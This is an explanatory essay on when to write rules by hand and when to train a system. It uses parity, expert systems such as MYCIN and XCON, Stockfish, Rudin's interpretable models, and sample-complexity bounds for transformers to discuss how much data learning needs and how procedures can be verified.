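# Learned procedures and hand-written rules: how much data learning takes and how the result can be checked

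## Two ways to get a procedure: writing it and learning it

A procedure is a fixed way of turning inputs into outputs, such as hours worked into a pay slip, a sentence into its translation, or an X-ray image into a diagnosis. Computers get their procedures in two ways. A programmer can write out the steps as hand-written rules, which may be ordinary code, a list of if-then statements, or an expert system (a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists). Or an engineer can collect examples of the task and run a program that changes a model's many adjustable numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs match the examples. The procedure stored in those parameters is a learned procedure.

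Anyone choosing between a written procedure and a learned one needs to know how much data the learned one takes and what would justify trusting either. Both questions are easier to follow on a task small enough to do by hand.

### Parity as a program

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For example, 01010 has two 1s, so its parity is 0, and 11010 has three, so its parity is 1. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses parity as a test case because it is "mechanistically easy but practically hard". The procedure is simple, but current AI systems reproduce it badly. Here is the procedure as code:

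```
def parity(bits):
    odd = 0
    for b in bits:
        if b == 1:
            odd = 1 - odd
    return odd
```

The program keeps one value, `odd`, and flips it at every 1. On 11010 the value runs through 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the last of these is the answer. A short proof shows that the program is right at every length. Before the first bit, `odd` is 0 and the count of 1s is zero, which is even. A 0 changes neither the count nor `odd`. A 1 switches the count between even and odd, and it also flips `odd`. After every bit, then, `odd` is 1 exactly when the count is odd, and the programmer needed no example strings.

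### Parity from examples

The other starting point is a table of inputs and their answers, with no recipe for computing them. For two-bit strings, the whole table has four rows: 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, 10 gives 1, and 11 gives 0.

A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by weights, adds up the products, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows a network that computes the two-bit table using a procedure specified by seven numbers, five weights and two thresholds. Both input bits feed the output unit with weight +1. They also feed a "hidden" unit with weight +1, which switches on only when its sum exceeds 1.5, so both bits must be 1. The hidden unit feeds the output unit with weight −2, and the output unit switches on when its sum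 exceeds 0.5. If the input is 01, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. If the input is 11, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

In that drawing a person picked the numbers. Training has to find them, and it usually starts from random values. The network processes an example, the training program compares the output with the correct answer (the target), and it then changes the weights so as to shrink the difference. The measure of total error is the loss; Rumelhart and colleagues used the squared differences between targets and outputs, added up over all examples. For a network without hidden units, their rule for changing a weight *w* is

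Δ*w* = η (*t* − *o*) *i*

where *t* is the target, *o* the output, *i* the input arriving through that weight and η a small number that sets the step size. Take a unit that simply outputs its weighted input, with weight 0.2, input 1 and target 1. The output is 0.2, so with η = 0.1 the weight grows by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, and the next output is 0.28. The error has shrunk a little, and thousands of such steps shrink it further.

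This is a simple case of gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program works out how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant, estimates the slope from a few examples at a time. The table contains no targets for hidden units, so the method that Rumelhart and colleagues set out passes error signals backwards from the output, layer by layer, to work out each hidden weight's share of the error. It also needs units that switch on gradually, since a hard threshold has no usable slope. Without hidden units, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but with them the descent can get stuck in a dip partway down, so the method isn't guaranteed to find the lowest loss. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely mattered in the tasks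 they tried.

The examples used to make these adjustments form the training set. Engineers hold back other examples, the test set, to measure how well the model does on inputs it was not trained on. Correct behaviour on such inputs is called generalisation, and sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Both depend on the training distribution, the range and frequency of situations from which the examples came. Veličković and colleagues trained a network on parity strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 steps, and tested each copy on unseen strings from the same range and on strings of 128 bits. The 128-bit strings tested length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. On the short strings, copies with a lower loss usually gave more correct answers (a correlation of −0.94). On the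 long strings the correlation was positive, so copies with a lower loss tended to give fewer correct answers, and the copy with the most correct answers had one of the worst losses.

The network in that experiment was a transformer, a design from 2017 that now underlies most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which can be single bits or, in text, words and pieces of words. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of computation behind one output does not grow with the input, whereas the loop above takes one step per bit. A large language model is a transformer with a very large number of parameters, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token. It generates text by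 adding one token at a time and processing the lengthened text again. Any intermediate steps it writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. These steps matter because a transformer that can write intermediate tokens can simulate any computation, given enough steps (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*).

### What a finite table leaves open

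Anyone can find the parity rule in the text of the program, but a table of examples only rules out the procedures that disagree with it. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives the arithmetic. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of *n* bits, and a yes/no rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> possible rules. At seven bits, that is 128 strings and about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> rules. If the training set contains the right answers for 64 of the strings, a rule that fits it can give any answers for the other 64. That leaves 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, possible rules, including parity. For each unseen string, half of these rules give 1 and half give 0, so a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than a coin toss.

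Adding the other 64 answers would fix the answer for every seven-bit string, but not for strings of any other length. The rule "parity up to 16 bits, and 0 for anything longer" matches parity on every string of up to 16 bits, so no amount of data from that range can exclude it.

Trained networks often do far better than a coin toss, so something besides the data must affect which of the surviving rules they learn. Mingard and colleagues repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and found that simple rules, meaning those whose column of answers compresses well, turned up far more often than complicated ones. They then trained small networks on 64 of the 128 strings from 1,000 random starting points. The networks all fitted the training set but learned many different rules. When the starting parameter values were more widely spread, which weakens the bias towards simplicity, the networks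 still fitted the training data but made clearly more mistakes on unseen strings if the target rule was simple. On very complex targets, networks did poorly with either spread of starting values. The published version of the work, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), attributes the success of such networks to this bias together with structure in the data. This is a good explanation of why learning works when the wanted rule is simple in this sense, but the wanted rule may not be simple. A network can also learn a shortcut, a procedure that gives the right answers on the training distribution by a method that fails elsewhere.

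More than one procedure can fit the data in working systems too, not just in the toy example of seven-bit strings. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports cases from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. In these cases, the same training set-up could return many models that scored equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in deployment. A good test score therefore rules out some procedures but may leave more than one.

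### Where the steps are, and how errors get fixed

Programmers can write the wrong rule too. Suppose the line that flips `odd` had been `odd = 1` instead. The program would still be right on every string with no 1s and every string with an odd number of them, which is more than half of all strings. It would be wrong on 01010. Someone who traced `odd` on that string would see it stay at 1 after the second 1 and would know which line to change, and that one change would fix every affected string.

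That works because code consists of parts with names and separate jobs. In a trained network, the steps are multiplications and additions that all look alike. The parameter values determine whether those steps compute parity or something else, and many parameters contribute to any one answer. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, points out that a reader puzzled by an ordinary program can study the code or ask whoever wrote it. Explaining a single weight would require going back through the entire training run.

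Engineers usually repair a learned procedure by training it further, with the cases it got wrong added to the examples. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, count this as an extra benefit of testing learned systems, since engineers can also use the data that exposed a fault to correct it. But retraining changes parameters that other answers depend on, so the engineer has to test those answers again too.

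More training doesn't always correct the error either. Veličković and colleagues studied a broad class of transformers that copy strings of bits. They proved that if such a model copies some string with near-perfect confidence however long the string grows, then at sufficient length it miscopies another string that differs by a single bit. The loss is averaged over all the bits, so one wrong bit in a very long string barely changes it. As the length grows, the loss on the miscopied string and its gradient both tend to zero, leaving gradient descent with no signal to correct the error.

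### Why the line is not sharp

The same machines run both kinds of procedure, each as a long sequence of exact instructions. Petricek remarks that someone who looked only at execution would see little difference between them. The code that carries out a network's arithmetic is hand-written and can have bugs.

A network can also be built without training. People chose the seven numbers in the 1985 drawing, and a compiler can turn programs written in C-RASP, a small programming language that Altabaa and colleagues describe, directly into transformers. C-RASP's central operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition. Altabaa and colleagues caution that even if a hand-built network solves a task, training is not guaranteed to find it, which matters for any question about data requirements.

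Written systems can also be hard to understand. Petricek's example is the large simulation programs of particle physics, where a reader can follow each instruction and still not understand the whole. Similarly, a reader can understand each rule in a rule base with thousands of interacting rules, but their combined effect may be no easier to predict than a network's. The remaining difference is that someone knows, or once knew, why each rule was there.

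People also have to state requirements whether a procedure is written or learned. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robustness, the property that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. This property covers every input near an example, including inputs that no data set contains, so a network cannot learn it from data alone and somebody has to write it down.

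### Verifying a procedure and checking an answer

A specification states precisely what a procedure must and must not do. Parity can be specified in one sentence: the output is 1 exactly when the number of 1s in the input is odd. Many tasks that people use learning for have no comparable specification. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they suggest specifying the whole car instead, for example by the minimum distance it must keep from any object.

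Verification means gathering evidence that a procedure meets its specification. Output checking confirms only that one particular answer is right, not that the next one will be. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) develops a theory of output checking. Its introductory example asks whether one can colour every point in a network red or blue so that each link joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns evidence. If the answer is yes, the evidence is the colouring. If the answer is no, it is a closed loop with an odd number of links, because the points on such a loop cannot alternate between two colours. A much simpler program, the checker, then checks the evidence. If it accepts the evidence, the answer is right, even if the program that produced it is complicated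 or faulty.

The same check would work on a trained network's answer, provided that the network also supplied the evidence. The method is useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. It helps little with parity, because confirming the answer means going through all the bits again, which is as much work as computing it. If the check rejects an answer, the user is left without one, so a procedure may still be too unreliable to use even when people can check its outputs.

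The procedure itself can be verified by testing, reading or proof. Testing runs the procedure on inputs for which the right output is already known. A tester can try all 128 strings of seven bits, but there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> strings of 128 bits, so any feasible test at that length covers only a sample. McConnell and colleagues cite the bug in Intel's Pentium processor as a fault that testing missed.

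Reading a procedure means working out what it does from its internals. For code, this means inspecting the text, as with the flipped `odd`. For trained networks, researchers in interpretability examine and alter the internals to find out what computation they perform.

Proof, or formal verification, shows mathematically that the procedure meets its specification for every input in a stated set. The argument about even and odd counts was an informal proof of this kind, covering strings of all lengths. For networks, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the typical claim is that every input satisfying one condition yields an output satisfying another, and a verification tool either confirms the claim or finds an input that breaks it. Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* says that formal proof guarantees the absence of errors but is impractical for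 most real-world programs. The guarantee also covers only what the proof describes. Seshia and colleagues explain that the verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and the property to prove, and a mistake in any of them carries over to the conclusion. McConnell and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, one would also have to verify the processor, the operating system and the compiler.

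## Deciding whether to write the rules or train a system

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual view, that people use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm that leads from one to the other. Someone with a real task also needs to ask whether an expert can state the rule, whether anyone can check that an answer is right, whether examples with correct answers exist, how serious a wrong answer would be, and how often the task changes.

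The first question is whether an expert can state the whole rule. If so, a programmer can write it down, and the seriousness of errors and the rate of change mostly affect how carefully to test and maintain the code. If nobody can state it, training needs either a way to score answers or a stock of examples. How serious errors would be then determines how much evidence people need before relying on the system, and the rate of change determines how soon that evidence goes out of date.

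| | Computing a tax | Filtering spam | Finding a tumour in a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert state the rule? | Yes, the law states it | Only in part | Only in part, and not in terms of pixels |
| Can anyone check an answer? | Yes, by recalculating | Yes, by reading the message | Often only later, by biopsy or follow-up |
| Do examples exist? | Yes, but nobody needs them | Yes, users mark junk mail every day | Yes, but specialists have to label them |
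| What does an error cost? | A wrong bill | Little for spam let through, more for a real message lost | A missed cancer or a needless biopsy |
| How often does the task change? | When the law does | Constantly, as senders adapt | Slowly, with new scanners and patients |

A simple income tax might charge 10% on the first 10,000 and 20% on the rest. Someone who earns 30,000 would owe 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000, and a few lines of code can calculate this. A network trained on old tax returns might get close to 5,000, but a tax bill has to be exact. If the legislature then raises the threshold to 12,000, the correct bill falls to 4,800. The programmer only has to change one number in the code, but every old return with an income above 10,000 now shows the wrong tax for training the network.

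Spam is different because senders change their messages to get past the filter. A list of suspicious words works until they start misspelling the words. Each time a user marks a message as junk, the filter's operator gets a new labelled example, so the operator can retrain the filter as spam changes. The operator may still write a few rules by hand, such as always accepting mail from the user's contacts.

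In the tumour task, a radiologist can describe some of what she looks for but cannot turn it into a rule about pixel values, so training is the obvious way to automate the job. But errors are serious and nobody can confirm most answers on the spot, so deciding to train a system for such a task does little to settle whether to use it.

### MYCIN's rules for infections

One of the most serious attempts to write down expert judgement was also in medicine. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on drugs for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the microbe. One of its rules, reproduced in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is bacteroides.

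The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among them and multiplies the rule's certainty factor by it. If the doctor is sure of the stain and the oxygen result but gives the rod shape a certainty of only 0.8, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The program works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieves all the rules that draw conclusions about identity and tests their conditions. If it lacks a fact needed to test a condition, it looks for other rules that would supply the fact, and if that fails, it prompts the doctor for it. If the doctor types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply. The program grew to about 500 rules.

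Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

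The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the treatable microbe in all ten cases, while five of the nine human prescribers missed it in at least one case.

MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the study is good evidence that the program matched specialists but weak evidence that it beat them. The 35% of ratings that marked MYCIN's prescriptions unacceptable can't be read as an error rate, because there was no agreed right answer and the study could only measure how often experts approved. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four evaluators wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable.

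Even so, MYCIN was never used in hospitals. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's own retrospective, the team had planned to test the program on the wards but never did, and it retired the infectious-disease rules in 1978. The retrospective attributes this to what the team had learned about introducing such a system into clinical practice, not to the quality of the advice.

The rules were also less transparent than they looked. A rule could record a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness), a definition, or a chance pattern at one hospital (more *E. coli* infections among left-handed patients), and all three kinds had the same form. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that underlying models of disease justify such rules, and that making this knowledge explicit would make the system easier to understand and modify. A doctor who typed WHY got the rule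 but not the reason for believing it, which gave little help in judging when the rule might no longer hold.

### Getting the rules out of experts

Somebody first had to get those rules from experts who had never written them down. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) called acquiring such knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building practical systems, and it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In his laboratory, an engineer worked through real cases with the expert and turned the answers into rules. The engineer then ran the program on further cases and took its mistakes back to the expert.

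PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests, shows how well the method can work. The engineers used 100 selected cases to get 55 rules from one specialist, and Feigenbaum notes that no medical textbook contained them. The specialist was sometimes surprised by the gaps and contradictions in what he had told the engineers. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as a match. The work took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering, partly because the team reused MYCIN's reasoning program without its medical rules.

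Feigenbaum explained the bottleneck by saying that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made much the same observation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that we can know more than we can tell. In one of his examples, people can pick out a familiar face among many others but usually cannot say how.

Feigenbaum, however, thought that patient work on many specific problems could uncover the private knowledge, and PUFF supports his view for a task whose inputs are a short list of named measurements. I would not expect the same for faces or scans. Even if a radiologist could name every feature she uses, such as an irregular edge, the programmer would still need a rule that defines "irregular edge" in terms of pixels. *Major Lessons from This Work* similarly recommends MYCIN's approach for problems that take an expert some time to reason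 through, and not for ones that an expert answers instantly.

Another way round the bottleneck is to have a program find the rules. Feigenbaum's group had already built DENDRAL, which works out the structure of molecules from instrument readings using chemists' rules about how molecules break apart. A second program, META-DENDRAL, searched for such rules in readings from molecules of known structure. It started with the most general rule, made it more specific step by step as long as the evidence supported it, and then removed or refined the rules that the data contradicted. In some tests it recreated rules that the chemists had supplied earlier. It also found rules for a family of ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out, and a chemistry journal published the rules.

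META-DENDRAL learned its rules from data, but a chemist could still read and criticise them. This was possible because the program searched for rules in a notation, supplied by people, that described molecules the way chemists do.

### Keeping the rules up to date

XCON, first called R1, turned a customer's requirements into a full specification for a computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, says the company had tried and failed to do this with a conventional program. According to the notes, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, was 95–98% accurate and saved about $25 million a year. These figures are second-hand, but they describe a system in daily use at a large company, and MYCIN was never used that way.

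XCON was hard to maintain. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reports that over seven years it grew to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or some 60 a week. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, so that it could rewrite XCON. Wright (1993) also reports that the most serious drawback to emerge after XCON went into use in 1981 was the effort of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

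Rules had been attractive partly because people could change them one at a time. Van Melle says MYCIN's developers could add, delete or modify individual rules without drastically affecting the system's overall performance. Experience with XCON, which had about twelve times as many rules, suggests that this advantage shrinks as a rule base grows.

Frequent change is a reason to train a system only when new examples come with it. Spam changes all the time, and the changes come with thousands of labelled examples. Digital had no such examples for a new processor, because nobody had ordered one yet. The engineers who designed it knew which cables and cabinets it needed, and someone had to write that knowledge down. That would still be necessary today, even if a language model drafted the code. The same is true when a tax law changes.

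### The case for learning

The best-known argument for learning is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that methods that can use more computation keep improving as its price falls, while methods that rely on their designers' knowledge of the task do well at first, then level off, and may even get in the way of further progress. He thinks researchers keep choosing the second kind because it brings quick results and is personally satisfying.

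His evidence is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features such as edge detectors.

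Sutton's examples are all tasks for which nobody could state a good rule, so they are not evidence against writing a tax program by hand. They are not evidence against hand-written code in general either, because Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and programmers write search routines. By his own account, learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. He opposes building human knowledge of a particular domain into the system.

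Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton within a week that image-recognition networks also contain human design, since people built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Sutton allows for this by listing convolution, the operation Brooks has in mind, among the few ideas that modern vision systems retain. The two disagree over how much such design matters. Sutton also concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so it should help a project with a fixed budget and a deadline next year.

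Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla at the time, argued in a 2017 post called *Software 2.0* that for many real problems it is easier to collect data on the behaviour one wants than to write the program. In his account, people state the goal, and training finds the parameters that meet it. He calls hand-written programs Software 1.0. He returned to the idea in *Verifiability* in November 2025, writing that "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify", while Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify.

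Karpathy uses "verify" to mean what the previous section called output checking. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the post, it must be possible to start a new attempt and to make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one. These conditions suit reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Willison also quotes Karpathy's review of that year, in which Karpathy wrote that training language models on automatically checkable tasks, such as mathematics and code puzzles, had become a major new stage in building them.

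The claim explains a good deal about which skills have improved fastest. Karpathy contrasts mathematics and code with creative and strategic work, where no program can mark the answers. But a marking program checks only the answers it is given. A network trained on parity, for instance, can earn every reward on short strings and still fail on long ones. So a network can do very well in training on a task that is "verifiable" in Karpathy's sense without anyone having verified the procedure it learned.

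For the tumour scan, the automatic check would have to compare the answer with a label that doctors have already assigned. That is enough to train a system, but it can't check the answer for a new patient's scan, which has no label yet.

### The case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from the consequences of an error. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* is about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. A black box is a model that people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. To remedy this, people often build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and offer it as an explanation.

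Rudin objects that a simple model used to explain a black box must be wrong in some cases, because a model that always agreed with the black box could replace it. If the simple model agrees in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a prisoner refused parole cannot tell whether his case is among them. She would rather start with a model that people can read.

The obvious worry is that a readable model will be less accurate. Rudin's main counterexample concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again and that can draw on more than 130 items of information. She and her colleagues ran an algorithm called CORELS on records from Broward County, Florida, to find the best short list of rules. The list predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is

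- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

For everybody else it predicts no arrest. On these records the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

The extra complexity of COMPAS did not make it measurably more accurate here than the three-line list, and both were wrong for roughly a third of the people. This does not show that the list is good enough to decide whether someone goes to jail, and the records count arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. But with the list, a defendant can check that the court has his age and record right, and his lawyer can object to the use of his sex.

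CORELS found these rules in data, as META-DENDRAL found its chemistry rules, so the list is a learned procedure, even though it is short and easy to read. Rudin's argument therefore supports explicit models whether people write them or programs learn them, and someone who accepts it can still accept most of what Karpathy says about training.

The standard reply is that the result holds mainly for tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or number of earlier offences. Rudin largely limits her claim to such data, where she says simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data are in good order. A scan has no such columns. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin points to image networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, which they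 can display. This helps, but a trained network still determines what counts as similar, and a reader cannot inspect that part the way they can inspect the rule list.

I think the reply is right about scans, but Rudin's argument still applies to courts, lenders and much of hospital administration, where the data are tabular. In those settings, anyone who proposes a black box should first have to show that a readable model does worse.

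### How Stockfish divides the work

A single program can also use both kinds of procedure. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, has two main parts. The search tries out moves, the replies to them, and so on. The evaluation scores each position where the search stops by how good it is for one side.

Suppose Stockfish has two possible moves. Move A allows replies that lead to positions it scores at +0.5 and −0.3, and move B allows replies that lead to +0.1 and +0.2. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for Stockfish, so A is worth −0.3, B is worth +0.1, and Stockfish plays B. The real search works the same way, but it goes many moves deeper and skips lines that cannot affect the choice.

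For years the evaluation was hand-written too. It added up terms for the pieces on the board, the pawn structure, king safety and other things chess players talk about. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network for the same job, using a design Yu Nasu invented for shogi, or Japanese chess. The inputs record where the pieces stand in relation to the king. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program can update the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough to run inside a deep search on an ordinary processor.

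The developers trained the network on millions of positions with values taken from searches of moderate depth, so nobody had to label them by hand. For the early networks, those searches used the old hand-written evaluation. The network thus learned to estimate directly values that had previously required a search several moves deep with the old evaluation, and the search could then use these better estimates.

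Stockfish's developers released version 12 in September 2020 and said that it would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous version. They kept the hand-written evaluation for very one-sided positions until February 2024, when they removed it in version 16.1, but the search is still hand-written.

The questions from the start of this section explain why Stockfish's search is hand-written and its evaluation is learned. A programmer can write out the rules of chess and the search completely, but even a grandmaster cannot state exactly what a position is worth. Learning suits that task because deeper searches and finished games supply ample examples, an error can only lose a game, and the rules of chess stay the same. The developers can also test any change by playing thousands of games against the previous version. The search makes up for some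 of the network's mistakes. If the network's score doesn't reflect a threat to the queen, the search will often reach the position in which the queen is gone. Other systems have learned chess from game records or self-play, with much less human chess knowledge built in.

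## How many examples it takes to learn a known rule

Rules that people already know, such as parity and addition, are better than chess for measuring how much data learning takes, because researchers can generate as many correctly labelled examples as they like and check every answer. Nobody knows the exact rule for what a chess position is worth, so nobody can say how close Stockfish's network has come to it. In practice a programmer would write parity and addition by hand, but experiments on learning them give some idea of what to expect when nobody can state the rule.

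The examples must contain enough information to single out the rule, and the training program must then find it. Most of the theory is about how much information the examples must contain, but most of the difficulty in learning parity comes from searching for the rule.

### Counting the candidate rules

Suppose a learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, *H*, that includes the right one. It looks at *m* examples and returns any candidate that agrees with all of them. Call a candidate bad if it gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A random example exposes a bad rule with probability greater than ε, so the rule survives *m* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below |*H*| e<sup>−εm</sup>. Requiring this to be no more than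 δ and solving for *m* gives

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |*H*| is the number of candidates, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ is the chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate is above ε.

Now suppose the candidates are all programs of 1,000 bits. The parity program has 108 characters, or 864 bits at 8 bits per character, so it is one of them once padded with blank lines. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> such programs, and ln 2<sup>1000</sup> is about 693.1. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and ln 100 is about 4.6. For 1% error, dividing the sum of 697.7 by 0.01 gives about 69,800 examples.

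Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 69 examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence adds about 230. Halving the tolerated error, however, doubles the total, so raising accuracy takes far more data than raising confidence.

The guarantee that 69,800 examples are enough covers only inputs from the same distribution as the examples. It also assumes a learner that can search all 2<sup>1000</sup> programs on the list, which no computer can do. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) give a similar bound in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* and point out that there are about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> possible programs of just 10 characters drawn from an alphabet of 128.

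Singhal and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with guesses from a language model. The model proposes programs that might fit the examples, a computer runs each one, and the method selects the program with the fewest errors on held-out examples. On tasks that included variants of parity and primality testing, this often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples. Transformers trained by gradient descent often fitted the same data but did not generalise reliably. The count of 200 excludes the huge amount of text and code used to train the language model beforehand, but the result shows that a good search can work with very little data about the task itself.

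### When the candidates cannot be counted

If a network's parameters can be any real numbers, its list of candidate rules is infinite, so ln |*H*| is useless. The usual replacement is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the network can produce every possible combination of yes/no labels, with parameters chosen separately for each combination.

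The rule "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*" has one parameter, *t*. It can give the number 5 either label, since *t* = 4 gives it a 1 and *t* = 6 gives it a 0. But it can never label a smaller number 1 and a larger number 0, so no value of *t* labels 5 as 1 and 8 as 0. The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that can be labeled in every possible way, is therefore 1. If a model can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, knowing the labels of 999 of them doesn't determine the label of the last. This is why the number of examples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension and to 1/ε.

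Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that a transformer with *L* layers, *W* parameters and inputs of length *T* has VC dimension at most of order *LW* log(*TW*), and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. The input length matters because attention can look up one of *T* positions. If those positions store different rows of labels, choosing one position fixes about log<sub>2</sub> *T* labels at once.

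For 4 layers, 3 million parameters and inputs of length 256, the formula gives 4 × 3,000,000 × ln(256 × 3,000,000), or about 2.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so only the order of magnitude, 10<sup>8</sup>, is meaningful. Altabaa and colleagues trained networks of about this size, and for some rules 65,536 examples or fewer were enough, less than a thousandth of 10<sup>8</sup>.

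The two results are compatible because the VC dimension describes the hardest rules and inputs that a model of this size could face, and simple rules may need far fewer examples. The theorem also assumes hard attention, where each position draws only on the highest-scoring position or positions, while Altabaa and colleagues used standard softmax attention, which gives some weight to every position. For softmax, the best upper bound that Yang and colleagues know of grows as a power of *T*. They also set aside the problem of finding parameters that fit the data.

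So the VC dimension is a poor way to estimate how much data a task needs. A team that thought it needed 10<sup>8</sup> examples might give up on a task for which a few thousand would have been enough.

### A bound for rules with a short program

A better estimate should account for how simple the rule is. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) try to make such an estimate for rules that can be written in C-RASP, the counting language whose programs can be compiled into transformers. Such a program gives a narrow transformer that computes the rule. A wider transformer also computes it if some of its parameters copy those of the narrow one and certain others are zero, which keeps the rest of the network from interfering. The remaining parameters can have any value, so many settings of the wide network compute the rule.

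The number of examples then depends on how many parameters must take particular values. For *L* layers of width *d* (the number of values the network keeps for each position) and *Q* possible values per parameter, the bound is of order *Ld* log *Q* / ε. Counting every parameter would give *Ld*<sup>2</sup> instead of *Ld*, so the reduction grows with the width of the network.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give the example of a C-RASP program with 7 operations and 9 variables that checks whether a string of brackets balances. With 7 layers, a width of 256, 256 possible values per parameter and 1% error, the full formula gives a requirement of more than 90 million examples, even if its one unspecified constant is zero. The bound improves how the requirement grows with width, but the number is still far too large to use for planning. The researchers call their results preliminary.

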